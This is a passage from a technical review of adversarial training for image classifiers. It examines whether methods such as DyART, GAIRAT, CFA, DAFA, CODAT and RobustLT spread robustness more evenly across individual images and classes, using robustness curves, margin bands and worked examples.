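Wang and Liu's own method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), encourages the logits to change at a steady rate between the clean image and the attacked one. If an attack lowers a logit from 4 to 1, the logit should be near 2.5 halfway between the two images. RPAT adds a penalty to the usual loss when the logits deviate from this pattern. On ResNet-18, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training from 46.74% to 48.00%, but lowered that of TRADES from 47.62% to 47.47%. Adding it to ReBAT raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a similar network and by 0.2 on WideResNet-34-10. RPAT applies the same penalty to every image,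 so its gains don't show that over-training on hard images was the problem.

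## How evenly robustness is spread over examples, compared with standard adversarial training

*Everyone Matters* claims that Dyna-CAT makes robustness fairer to individual images. Testing this claim requires a definition of fairness and results at perturbation budgets besides 8/255.

### Four meanings of evenness

Compared with standard adversarial training, a method could spread robustness more evenly in at least four senses:

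- The smallest margin is larger.
- Fewer images are vulnerable at a chosen budget.
- The margins are less unequal.
- No image has a smaller margin than before.

These can disagree even with four images. The table compares a baseline with four invented alternatives. Margins are in units of 1/255, and an image is vulnerable if its margin is below 8. The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average gap between two randomly drawn margins, divided by twice the mean margin. It is zero when all margins are equal.

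| Training | Margins of the four images | Smallest | Vulnerable | Gini | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2, 6, 9, 19 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | – |
| A | 4, 5, 7, 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.23 | 3 |
| B | 1, 9, 9, 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| C | 3, 7, 10, 28 | 3 | 2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| D | 6, 2, 9, 19 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |

Method A has the largest minimum margin and the least inequality, but robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 50% to 25% because it reduces the margins of three images. Method B has the best robust accuracy but reduces the weakest image's margin. Method C increases every image's margin but also increases inequality, since the strongest image gains most. Method D swaps the margins of two images, so one loses two thirds of its margin while every summary of the overall distribution stays the same.

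The smallest margin is not much use for comparing methods on a real test set. A typical robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 15% of the unaltered test images, and if those count as having a margin of zero, the smallest margin is zero for every method. A more practical measure is the share of images that an attacker can make the network misclassify with a very small perturbation, such as 2/255.

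### What the robustness curve contains

The robustness curve gives that share for every budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced it as a way to treat robustness as a function of the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it as the share of N test images whose margin exceeds ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

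The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Misclassified images get a margin of zero, so ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, and the curve never rises as the margin increases.

The difference between two points on the curve is the share of images with margins between those two budgets. If a network has 71% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 53% at 8/255, then 18% of the images have margins between 4/255 and 8/255. The area under the whole curve is the mean margin, and the Gini coefficient follows from the curve too:

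$$G = 1 - \frac{\int \rho(\varepsilon)^2\, d\varepsilon}{\int \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}$$

So we can use the curve to judge evenness in three of the four senses, but not in the fourth, because the curve doesn't show which image has which margin.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argued that tests at a single budget miss properties essential for comparing classifiers. For example, the ranking of two networks can change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked ten robust ImageNet networks by AutoAttack accuracy at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, every network moved by at least two places.

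### Distances compared between groups

A related measure comes from research on fairness between groups of people. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call a classifier biased in its robustness if one group of inputs lies much closer to the decision boundary than the rest, or much farther from it. For a group P and a distance τ, they measure

$$RB(P, \tau) = \big|\Pr(R > \tau \mid x \in P) - \Pr(R > \tau \mid x \notin P)\big|$$

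counting only correctly classified inputs. In their toy example, two classifiers both label every point correctly. With the first, an attacker with a budget of τ can fool 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With the second, the attacker can fool 30% of each, so the bias disappears without any change in clean accuracy.

The measure compares the two groups' shares of safe inputs, not their average distances. The study also compares the areas under the two groups' curves, which avoids choosing τ. Exact distances are available only for simple models, so for deep networks the study used adversarial attacks to get upper limits on the distance and randomised smoothing to get lower limits. Smoothing averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input, so its limits apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

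A test on 151 groups from five datasets compared attacks and smoothing with exact distances to the decision boundary in a linear model. Attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 groups, and smoothing did so for 101.

This measure can miss inequality between individual images. If two groups each contain one image with a margin of 1/255 and one with a margin of 15/255, the bias is zero at every τ. The groups can be classes, as in most later work on fairness in adversarial training, but margins can still vary among cats when the bias between cats and trucks is zero.

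### Five budgets on one network

Xu and colleagues published the most useful data for this comparison. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each method and ran AutoAttack at five budgets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
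| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 19.01 | 7.55 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96 | 77.65 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 31.57 | 16.98 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the percentage of test images in each margin band, in units of 1/255:

| Training | Misclassified | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–8 | 8–12 | 12–16 | Over 16 |
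|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.35 | 6.57 | 7.84 | 18.04 | 20.26 | 16.82 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 17.08 | 5.23 | 7.01 | 16.40 | 17.63 | 15.06 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 16.78 | 8.98 | 9.82 | 20.40 | 17.57 | 12.67 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 13.41 | 9.87 | 12.08 | 26.48 | 19.15 | 11.46 | 7.55 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 16.04 | 6.31 | 8.54 | 18.97 | 18.57 | 14.59 | 16.98 |
| DyART | 14.45 | 6.34 | 7.48 | 17.04 | 18.95 | 14.95 | 20.79 |

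Under standard adversarial training, 20.92% of the images are either misclassified or have a margin below 2/255. DyART lowers this to 20.79%, a difference of 13 images in 10,000. The two methods' accuracies at 2/255 varied between runs by 0.12 and 0.14 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

At the other end of the distribution, the share of images that survive an attack at 16/255 rises from 16.12% with standard adversarial training to 20.79% with DyART. (DyART's other figure of 20.79% matches this one by coincidence.) DyART's advantage grows with the attack budget, from 0.13 percentage points at 2/255 to 0.49 at 4/255, 1.49 at 8/255, 2.80 at 12/255 and 4.67 at 16/255. This pattern is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a method designed to enlarge the smallest margins first, and on this evidence the weakest images gain little.

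DyART's extra robustness at large budgets comes partly from its mild preference for small margins and its high cutoff of 16/255. This robustness isn't specific to DyART, since TRADES has even more images with margins above 16/255.

GAIRAT did worse than standard adversarial training on the images it was designed to help. It has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but a larger share of its images, 23.28%, are misclassified or have margins below 2/255. The share for MMA is 25.76%. Adding weights to TRADES didn't reduce this share, which is 22.35% for MAIL-TRADES and 22.31% for TRADES.

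Ranking the methods by inequality gives much the same order. With margins capped at 16/255 and linear interpolation between the measured points on each curve, the Gini coefficient is 0.39 for both standard adversarial training and DyART, 0.40 for TRADES, 0.41 for MAIL-TRADES, 0.43 for GAIRAT and 0.45 for MMA. The cap hides differences among the most robust images, and DyART has more of these than standard adversarial training, so its robustness may look slightly more even than it is.

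The comparison depends on whether misclassified images are counted. Nanda and colleagues' measure includes only correctly classified images, of which 93.7% survive an attack at 2/255 under TRADES, against 92.3% under standard adversarial training. TRADES then looks better for weak images, but mainly because it misclassifies more images before any attack, and the measure excludes those.

### What does help the weakest images?

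Xu and colleagues ran other experiments that qualify the result. They varied α, which sets how strongly DyART favours small margins, and r₀, the margin at which it stops pushing the decision boundary away. They also trained networks with group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. The table gives the percentage of images at the two ends of the distribution.

| Training | Misclassified | Margin 0–2/255 | Margin over 16/255 |
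|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.35 | 6.57 | 16.12 |
| DyART, α = 0 | 14.90 | 6.42 | 21.55 |
| DyART, α = 3 | 14.45 | 6.34 | 20.79 |
| DyART, α = 8 | 13.64 | 6.52 | 20.08 |
| DyART, α = 5, r₀ = 32/255 | 18.48 | 5.94 | 26.30 |
| DyART, α = 3, generated images | 6.31 | 4.61 | 22.84 |
| Standard, group normalisation | 14.64 | 8.20 | 12.40 |
| Friendly TRADES, group normalisation | 13.42 | 7.62 | 13.22 |
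| DyART, α = 8, group normalisation | 14.36 | 7.44 | 16.55 |

Raising α from 0 to 8 lowers the share of images that are misclassified or have a margin below 2/255 from 21.32% to 20.16%, but it also lowers the share with margins above 16/255. Compared with standard training, almost all of the improvement at α = 8 comes from classifying more unaltered images correctly, and the share with margins between 0 and 2/255 hardly changes.

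The cutoff has a larger effect. With r₀ = 32/255, more than a quarter of the images have margins above 16/255, but 24.42% are misclassified or have margins below 2/255. Pushing the boundary farther from images that are already safe seems to leave the weak ones less robust, although this run also used a smaller weight on the margin loss.

DyART has a clearer advantage with group normalisation, where the share of very weak images falls from 22.84% to 21.80%, a larger drop than the variation between runs. But friendly adversarial training combined with TRADES has an even lower share, 21.04%. Friendly training gives vulnerable images weaker attacks, so this result is some evidence against the worry that weak attacks in training leave those images undefended, at least at this very small budget. At 8/255, the friendly-trained network is about two points less robust than the DyART network.

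The results on Tiny-ImageNet resemble the main CIFAR-10 result. Compared with standard adversarial training, DyART raised robust accuracy by 0.48 percentage points at 2/255 and 2.60 points at 16/255. The second gain is far larger in relative terms, since standard adversarial training classified only 3.05% of images correctly under attack at 16/255.

Adding ten million generated images to DyART's training set helped the weakest images more than any of these changes did. The share of misclassified or very weak images fell from 20.79% to 10.92%, while the share with margins above 16/255 rose by only two percentage points. The Gini coefficient, calculated with the same cap as before, fell from 0.39 to 0.30. However, the network also trained for six times as many epochs, and Xu and colleagues didn't train a standard network on the same data. We therefore can't attribute the improvement to DyART,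 and extra data might well make standard training more even too.

### The same image under two methods

These comparisons are all between distributions, so they don't show which images gained or lost robustness. At 8/255, DyART's robust accuracy is 1.49 percentage points higher than that of standard adversarial training. The curves would be the same whether 1.49% of the images became robust and none became vulnerable, or 20% became robust and 18.51% became vulnerable.

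Boundary speed is a per-image measure, but Xu and colleagues measured DyART's improvement in it on the training batch that produced the update. The curves instead describe test images at the end of training.

Networks with similar overall robustness can be robust on quite different images. Scionis and colleagues estimated the ℓ∞ margins of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images on 20 robust networks and took the largest margin for each image. The best single network's mean margin was 87.7% of the mean of these maxima, so choosing the best network for each image would increase the average margin by about 14%. Some of this gain is an artefact, because the largest of 20 imprecise estimates tends to be an overestimate.

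Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) came closest to a paired test in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They studied what happens when a better network replaces a deployed robust one, and counted "robustness negative flips", images on which an attack fails against the old network but succeeds against the new one. Using seven CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, 2,000 test images and a budget of 8/255, they found flips on roughly 2% to 6% of images even when the new network was more robust overall.

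One of their pairs replaces a network from friendly adversarial training with one from standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy rises from 55.95% to 58.45%, but 5.15% of the images flip from robust to vulnerable, so 7.65% must have flipped the other way. Almost 13% of the images therefore changed, for a net gain of 2.5 points. The two networks differed in more than their training method, so this isn't evidence about friendly training itself, but it does show that a small difference in robust accuracy can hide changes in many individual images.

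Angioni and colleagues also tried to prevent these losses. Their method trains the new network further on attacked images and penalizes it when its outputs move away from the old network's on attacked images that the old network classified correctly. The average share of flipped images fell only from 4.9% to 4.7% over the ten replacements with the most flips. Making no image worse, the strictest of the four senses of evenness, appears to be difficult even for a method that aims at it.

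A proper test of the fairness claim would need to separate the effect of the training method from the luck of a particular run. It could work like this:

1. Train several networks with standard adversarial training and several with the other method, using the same architecture, data and schedule.
2. Estimate every test image's margin on every network with several attacks, and keep the smallest successful perturbation. Give misclassified images a margin of zero.
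3. Use half of the standard networks to sort the images from weakest to strongest.
4. In each part of this ranking, compare the other method's margins with those from the remaining standard networks.
5. Count the images whose average margin shrinks, and compare this with the number that shrinks between two sets of standard networks.

The third step uses separate networks because of regression to the mean. Suppose an image's margin averages 5/255 under standard training but was 3/255 in one run. If that run is used to select weak images, this image will probably show a gain of about 2/255 in the next run, even if the method is the same. Without separate networks, almost any method would seem to help the weakest images.

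Attack strength is another difficulty, because a method can seem to have enlarged margins when attacks only work less well against its networks. AutoAttack and the ensemble of attacks that Scionis and colleagues built differed by an average of 0.2 points in ℓ∞ robust accuracy on 13 networks, a small difference but larger than DyART's 0.13-point advantage at 2/255.

No published study seems to have compared DyART, GAIRAT or MMA with standard adversarial training on how evenly they spread robustness over examples. It is therefore still unknown whether any of the three helps the images that standard adversarial training leaves least robust.

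### Margin-drop coordinates

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a measure that breaks down how an attack succeeds or fails on each correctly classified image. This measure could add detail to a paired comparison. The "budget" in the title is the number of attack steps, while the perturbation budget ε stays fixed.

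They start with M, the unaltered image's logit margin over the runner-up class, and compare it with three reductions in this gap:

- L is the largest reduction within ε if the network were linear around the image. For ℓ∞ attacks it is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.
- D₁ is the reduction that a single gradient step actually achieves.
- D_k is the reduction that PGD achieves in k steps.

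Dividing by L makes the results independent of the scale of the logits and gives three coordinates:

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L - D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{L}$$

The slack λ is the original gap. The shortfall κ measures how far the single step falls short of the linear prediction, and the drift ρ_k (unrelated to the robustness curve) is the additional reduction that PGD finds. The gap that remains after the attack, again divided by L, is

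$$m_k = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k$$

The k-step attack fails if m_k is positive. For example, if M is 3, L is 2, one step reduces the gap by 1.5 and ten steps reduce it by 2.5, then λ is 1.5, κ is 0.25 and the drift ρ₁₀ is 0.5. This makes m₁₀ 0.25, so the attack fails. If 200 steps reduce the gap by 3.2, the drift ρ₂₀₀ is 0.85 and m₂₀₀ is −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

Multiplying the slack by ε estimates the margin as if the boundary were flat, as in the first step of FAB. At a budget of 8/255, a slack of 1.5 gives an estimated margin of 12/255. In this example the true margin is below 8/255, which a ten-step attack wouldn't have revealed.

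Huang and colleagues tested the coordinates on 42 pretrained image networks, keeping each network fixed and training only a linear classifier on its output. Of the images one network initially classified correctly, it still classified 60.1% correctly after a ten-step attack but only 8.4% after 200 steps. Across the 42 networks, the share still classified correctly after ten steps had almost no correlation with how much robustness was lost at 200 steps (a rank correlation of −0.006). The median drift at ten steps predicted that loss well, with a correlation of 0.811.

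The coordinates also distinguish between images that look equally safe. In one network, Huang and colleagues selected images with similar slack whose shortfall and drift nearly cancelled. Of these, 91.7% survived 200 attack steps when both quantities were small, but only 33.3% did when both were large. An image in the second group could easily appear to have gained margin under a new training method just because the attack needed more steps.

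One paired comparison matched four adversarially robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture, using 3,432 cases in which both networks classified the unaltered image correctly. Across the pairs, the median change in slack for the same image ranged from +4.27 to +39.18, while the change in drift ranged from −0.93 to +0.01. The robust networks therefore resisted attacks mainly because their original gaps were much larger relative to L. The published medians don't show whether the weakest images gained as much as the others, and none of the four comparisons was between two kinds of adversarial training.

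## Class-wise calibrated training: fairness between classes instead of examples

Fairness between classes is easier to measure than fairness between images, because it needs only one attack at one budget. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training creates large differences in accuracy between the classes of CIFAR-10, although every class has the same number of images. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, and tested it with PGD at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

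| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

(The paper's figures for cats vary slightly from one place to another. These come from its comparison of the four classes.)

The gap in clean accuracy between cars and cats grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. The ordinarily trained network had no robust accuracy in any class. Adversarial training made every class more robust, but cars gained almost four times as much as cats.

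### Why the harder class pays more

Xu, Liu and colleagues explain the gap with two classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder. Suppose each input is a single number, the easy class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold that makes the fewest errors is −0.34.

If an attacker can move every input by up to 1, training against this attack is like training on two classes whose centres are each 1 closer to zero. The best threshold then becomes 0.24. The table gives the error rates in percent.

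| Threshold | Hard, clean | Easy, clean | Hard, attacked | Easy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary) | 12.1 | 4.8 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| 0.24 (adversarial) | 18.9 | 1.3 | 35.2 | 10.8 |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but does so by moving the boundary towards the hard class. Here the hard class even becomes less robust, which didn't happen to cats on CIFAR-10.

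### Measuring the gap between classes

Papers usually measure fairness between classes by worst-class robust accuracy, the lowest robust accuracy of any class. Some also report the gap between the best and worst classes, or the standard deviation or variance of accuracy across classes.

The gap and the spread can be small because accuracy is low in every class. The ordinarily trained network above has a gap of zero under attack, since it fails on everything. Worst-class accuracy doesn't have this flaw, but it is noisy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of test images alone.

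Worst-class accuracy also changes a lot during training. In *CFA*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) saw it differ by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs while overall robust accuracy changed by less than one. In one run, the most robust checkpoint had 53.2% robust accuracy overall and 23.5% on its worst class. Two epochs later, the figures were 52.6% and 28.1%.

### CFA: weaker attacks on hard classes

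Wei and colleagues argue that training with strong attacks harms hard classes. In their model, an attacker can flip an input's many weak features but not its one robust feature. The robust feature matches the label more often in the easy class than in the hard one, say 85% of the time against 70%. Training with a larger attack budget makes the classifier rely more on the robust feature. With a large enough budget, the classifier uses only that feature, and its accuracy is 85% on the easy class and 70% on the hard one, with or without an attack. As the budget grows toward that point, the hard class loses more clean accuracy and gains less robust accuracy than the easy class.

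The theory predicts only a smaller gain in robustness for the hard class, but in the experiments its robustness fell. Wei and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them at 8/255. Around the epochs when robust accuracy peaked, the easy classes kept improving as the training budget grew, while birds, cats and deer got worse once the budget passed 8/255. Late in training, larger budgets helped every class, apparently by reducing robust overfitting.

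Their method, class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), therefore sets a budget for each class k after every epoch:

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

Here t_k is the share of the class's training images that the network classified correctly under attack in the last epoch. With λ₁ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, a class with t_k = 30% gets a budget of 6.4/255, and a class with t_k = 80% gets 10.4/255. If a budget is too small, t_k rises, which raises the budget again. This resembles IAAT, but with one budget per class instead of one per image.

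When CFA is combined with TRADES, the same rule sets the coefficient β, which weights robustness against clean accuracy. With a base value of 6 and an offset of 0.5, the hard class gets β = 4.8 and the easy class gets β = 7.8. CFA also divides each image's loss by 1 + β_k, so that classes with a large β don't dominate the update. The clean loss therefore gets more weight for the hard class than for the easy one.

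The third component deals with the fluctuations by changing how CFA computes an exponential moving average (EMA) of the network's weights, a common way to smooth training. CFA adds a checkpoint to the average only if the checkpoint's worst-class robust accuracy is at least 20% on a held-out set of 100 images per class.

The table gives AutoAttack results in percent on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, averaged over five runs. For each run, Wei and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy.

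| Training | Clean | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3 | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| Standard + EMA | 81.9 | 49.6 | 21.3 |
| Standard + CFA | 80.8 | 50.1 | 24.4 |
| TRADES | 82.3 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| TRADES + EMA | 81.2 | 49.7 | 24.2 |
| TRADES + CFA | 80.4 | 50.1 | 26.5 |
| Friendly | 84.6 | 45.7 | 17.2 |
| Friendly + CFA | 82.1 | 49.6 | 20.9 |

CFA raises worst-class accuracy by 4.3 points over standard adversarial training and average accuracy by 3.4. Plain weight averaging accounts for most of the gain in average accuracy, but only 1.2 points of the worst-class gain. The class budgets alone raise worst-class accuracy from 20.1% to 22.8%. With TRADES, the class budgets and coefficients together reach 23.8%, slightly less than plain weight averaging.

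### DAFA: stronger attacks on hard classes

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that a class is hard mainly because similar classes surround it. They trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. Across CIFAR-10, a class's accuracy rose with its average distance from the other classes but did not correlate with its spread, which counts against the explanation based on two classes of different widths. However, Lee and colleagues measured these distances in a trained network's internal features. A network that confuses cats with dogs will probably place them close together, so the distance may partly result from the difficulty.

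Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA) shifts weight from each class to its harder neighbours. Let p_i(j) be the average probability that the network gives class j on images of class i. After 70 epochs of normal training, DAFA compares every pair of classes. If p_i(i) is lower than p_j(j), class i is the harder one, so its weight rises by λ·p_i(j)·p_j(j) and the weight of class j falls by the same amount.

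Suppose the network gives cat images an average probability of 0.4 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and gives dog images 0.5 for dog and truck images 0.8 for truck. With λ = 1, DAFA moves 0.125 of weight from dogs to cats but only 0.016 from trucks to cats. If each class starts with a weight of 1 and we count only these two comparisons, the weights become 1.141 for cats, 0.875 for dogs and 0.984 for trucks. DAFA multiplies both the clean loss and the attack budget by the class's weight, so the budget becomes 9.1/255 for cats and 7.0/255 for dogs. CFA would instead weaken the attacks on cats.

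Lee and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack designed to be faster than AutoAttack. Xu, Liu and colleagues proposed FRL, which fine-tunes a robust network with larger loss weights and perturbation budgets for the classes on which it performs worse.

| Training | Clean | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.04 | 49.80 | 21.31 |
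| TRADES + FRL | 82.97 | 44.68 | 25.84 |
| TRADES + CFA | 79.81 | 50.78 | 27.62 |
| TRADES + DAFA | 81.63 | 49.05 | 30.53 |

DAFA helps the worst class most while lowering average accuracy by less than a point, and it does not use the weight averaging that CFA includes.

DAFA and CFA can both work with opposite budget rules partly because the budgets contribute little to either method. DAFA's budgets alone raised the worst class's accuracy by 2.3 points, while its loss weights alone raised it by 6.8. CFA's budgets alone added 2.7 points to standard adversarial training and 0.8 to TRADES. Gains this small are hard to separate from the variation between runs.

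The experiment behind CFA is also consistent with DAFA's rule. Wei and colleagues raised the budget for all classes at once, so cats may have done worse because the attacks on dogs and deer got stronger too. When Lee and colleagues trained networks to separate only birds from cats, the class with the larger budget did better, both with and without an attack. A larger budget for one class pushes the boundary towards the other.

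### CODAT and the fairness elasticity coefficient

In January 2025, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, replaced such hand-made rules with an optimisation problem. Their method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), keeps the shared budget and changes only the weight of each class. It trains against the least favourable class weights that stay within a set distance η of equal weights. If L_k is the average attack loss of class k, this amounts to minimising

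$$\bar{L} + \sqrt{\eta\, \mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

where the mean and variance are taken over the K classes. The weight of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}}\,\big(L_k - \bar{L}\big)\right)$$

With three classes whose losses are 1, 2 and 3, and η = 0.3, the weights are 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. The weights can also be negative. At η = 0.8, which Zhi and colleagues used for a larger network, a class gets a negative weight if its loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean, so the update increases that class's loss. The losses are computed on single batches of 128 images, about 13 per class, so some of the variation between class losses is noise.

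Compared with standard adversarial training, CODAT raised a ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.80% to 32.30%. Average robust accuracy fell from 47.01% to 46.57%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points. On WideResNet-34-10, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 22.30% to 33.40%, and the average rose from 47.51% to 50.16%. The comparison didn't include CFA or DAFA.

Zhi and colleagues combine the two goals in one number, the fairness elasticity coefficient (FEC). They subtract the relative loss in average accuracy from the relative gain in worst-class accuracy, then raise e to the power of the result. For the ResNet-18, worst-class accuracy rose by 71.8% and average accuracy fell by 0.9%, so the FEC is e^0.709, or 2.03. A value above 1 means the worst class gained proportionally more than the average lost.

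Relative gains exaggerate small changes from a low base. CODAT raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image, since each class has 100 test images. Its FEC there was 2.81, higher than on CIFAR-10, where the difference was 135 images.

### A label-based method and rare classes

In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (March 2025), Amerehi and Healy tried to narrow the gaps by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with labels that record both an image's class and how it was altered. They report a 53.50% improvement in robustness, which is the relative drop in average error under 40-step PGD, from 70.32% to 32.70%. They also report a 5.73% reduction in class imbalance, which is the relative drop in the standard deviation of clean error across classes, from 17.78 to 16.76 points. Under attack, the standard deviation of error across classes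 fell only slightly, from 15.77 to 15.33 points.

The gain in robustness is also doubtful. The attack added only six points to the network's clean error of 26.70%, and it probably missed some adversarial examples, since it left an ordinarily trained network with 5.94% accuracy. Amerehi and Healy didn't run AutoAttack.

In May 2026, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, turned to long-tailed data, where a few classes supply most of the training images. Networks tend to favour common classes, so their method, RobustLT, uses stronger attacks on rare ones to push the boundary back. If K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and P(y) is the share of images in class y, the budget is

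$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\, \frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\;\varepsilon$$

For three classes with 70%, 20% and 10% of the images and α = 0.2, the budgets are 6.4/255, 11.3/255 and 12.5/255. The average over all images stays at 8/255. RobustLT also raises every budget gradually from zero early in training, much as Ding and colleagues did to make training at 24/255 possible.

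Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested RobustLT on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest. For the rarest 80% of classes, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 13.28% with standard adversarial training, 15.23% with DAFA, 15.41% with CFA and 16.32% with RobustLT. An existing method that combines data augmentation with a loss corrected for class sizes reached 18.79% on its own and 23.34% with RobustLT. They also report that RobustLT improves accuracy under AutoAttack.

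### Equal classes, unequal images

A method can close the robustness gap between classes without evening out robustness across images, or do the reverse. The table shows three invented outcomes for four cats and four cars, with margins in units of 1/255 and robust accuracy measured at 8/255.

| Outcome | Cat margins | Car margins | Robust, cats | Robust, cars | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2, 4, 6, 12 | 6, 10, 12, 20 | 25% | 75% | 0.33 |
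| Equal classes | 1, 1, 16, 18 | 1, 2, 15, 18 | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| More equal images | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0% | 100% | 0.11 |

Overall robust accuracy is 50% and the mean margin is 9/255 in all three outcomes. In the second, the classes have the same robust accuracy and mean margin, but half the images in each class are easier to attack than any image in the baseline, except for one car that ties with the baseline's weakest cat. In the third, margins are far more equal than in the baseline and the smallest is 7/255 instead of 2/255, but the gap in robust accuracy between the classes is 100 points, twice the baseline's.

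Friendly adversarial training offers some evidence that adjusting attacks for individual images need not help the weakest class. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, it raised clean accuracy on the worst class from 63.9% to 69.2% compared with standard adversarial training, but lowered worst-class robust accuracy from 20.1% to 17.2%. CFA uses the same budget for every image in a class. If its budget for cats is 6.4/255, it attacks a cat with a margin of 2/255 as strongly as one with a margin of 12/255.
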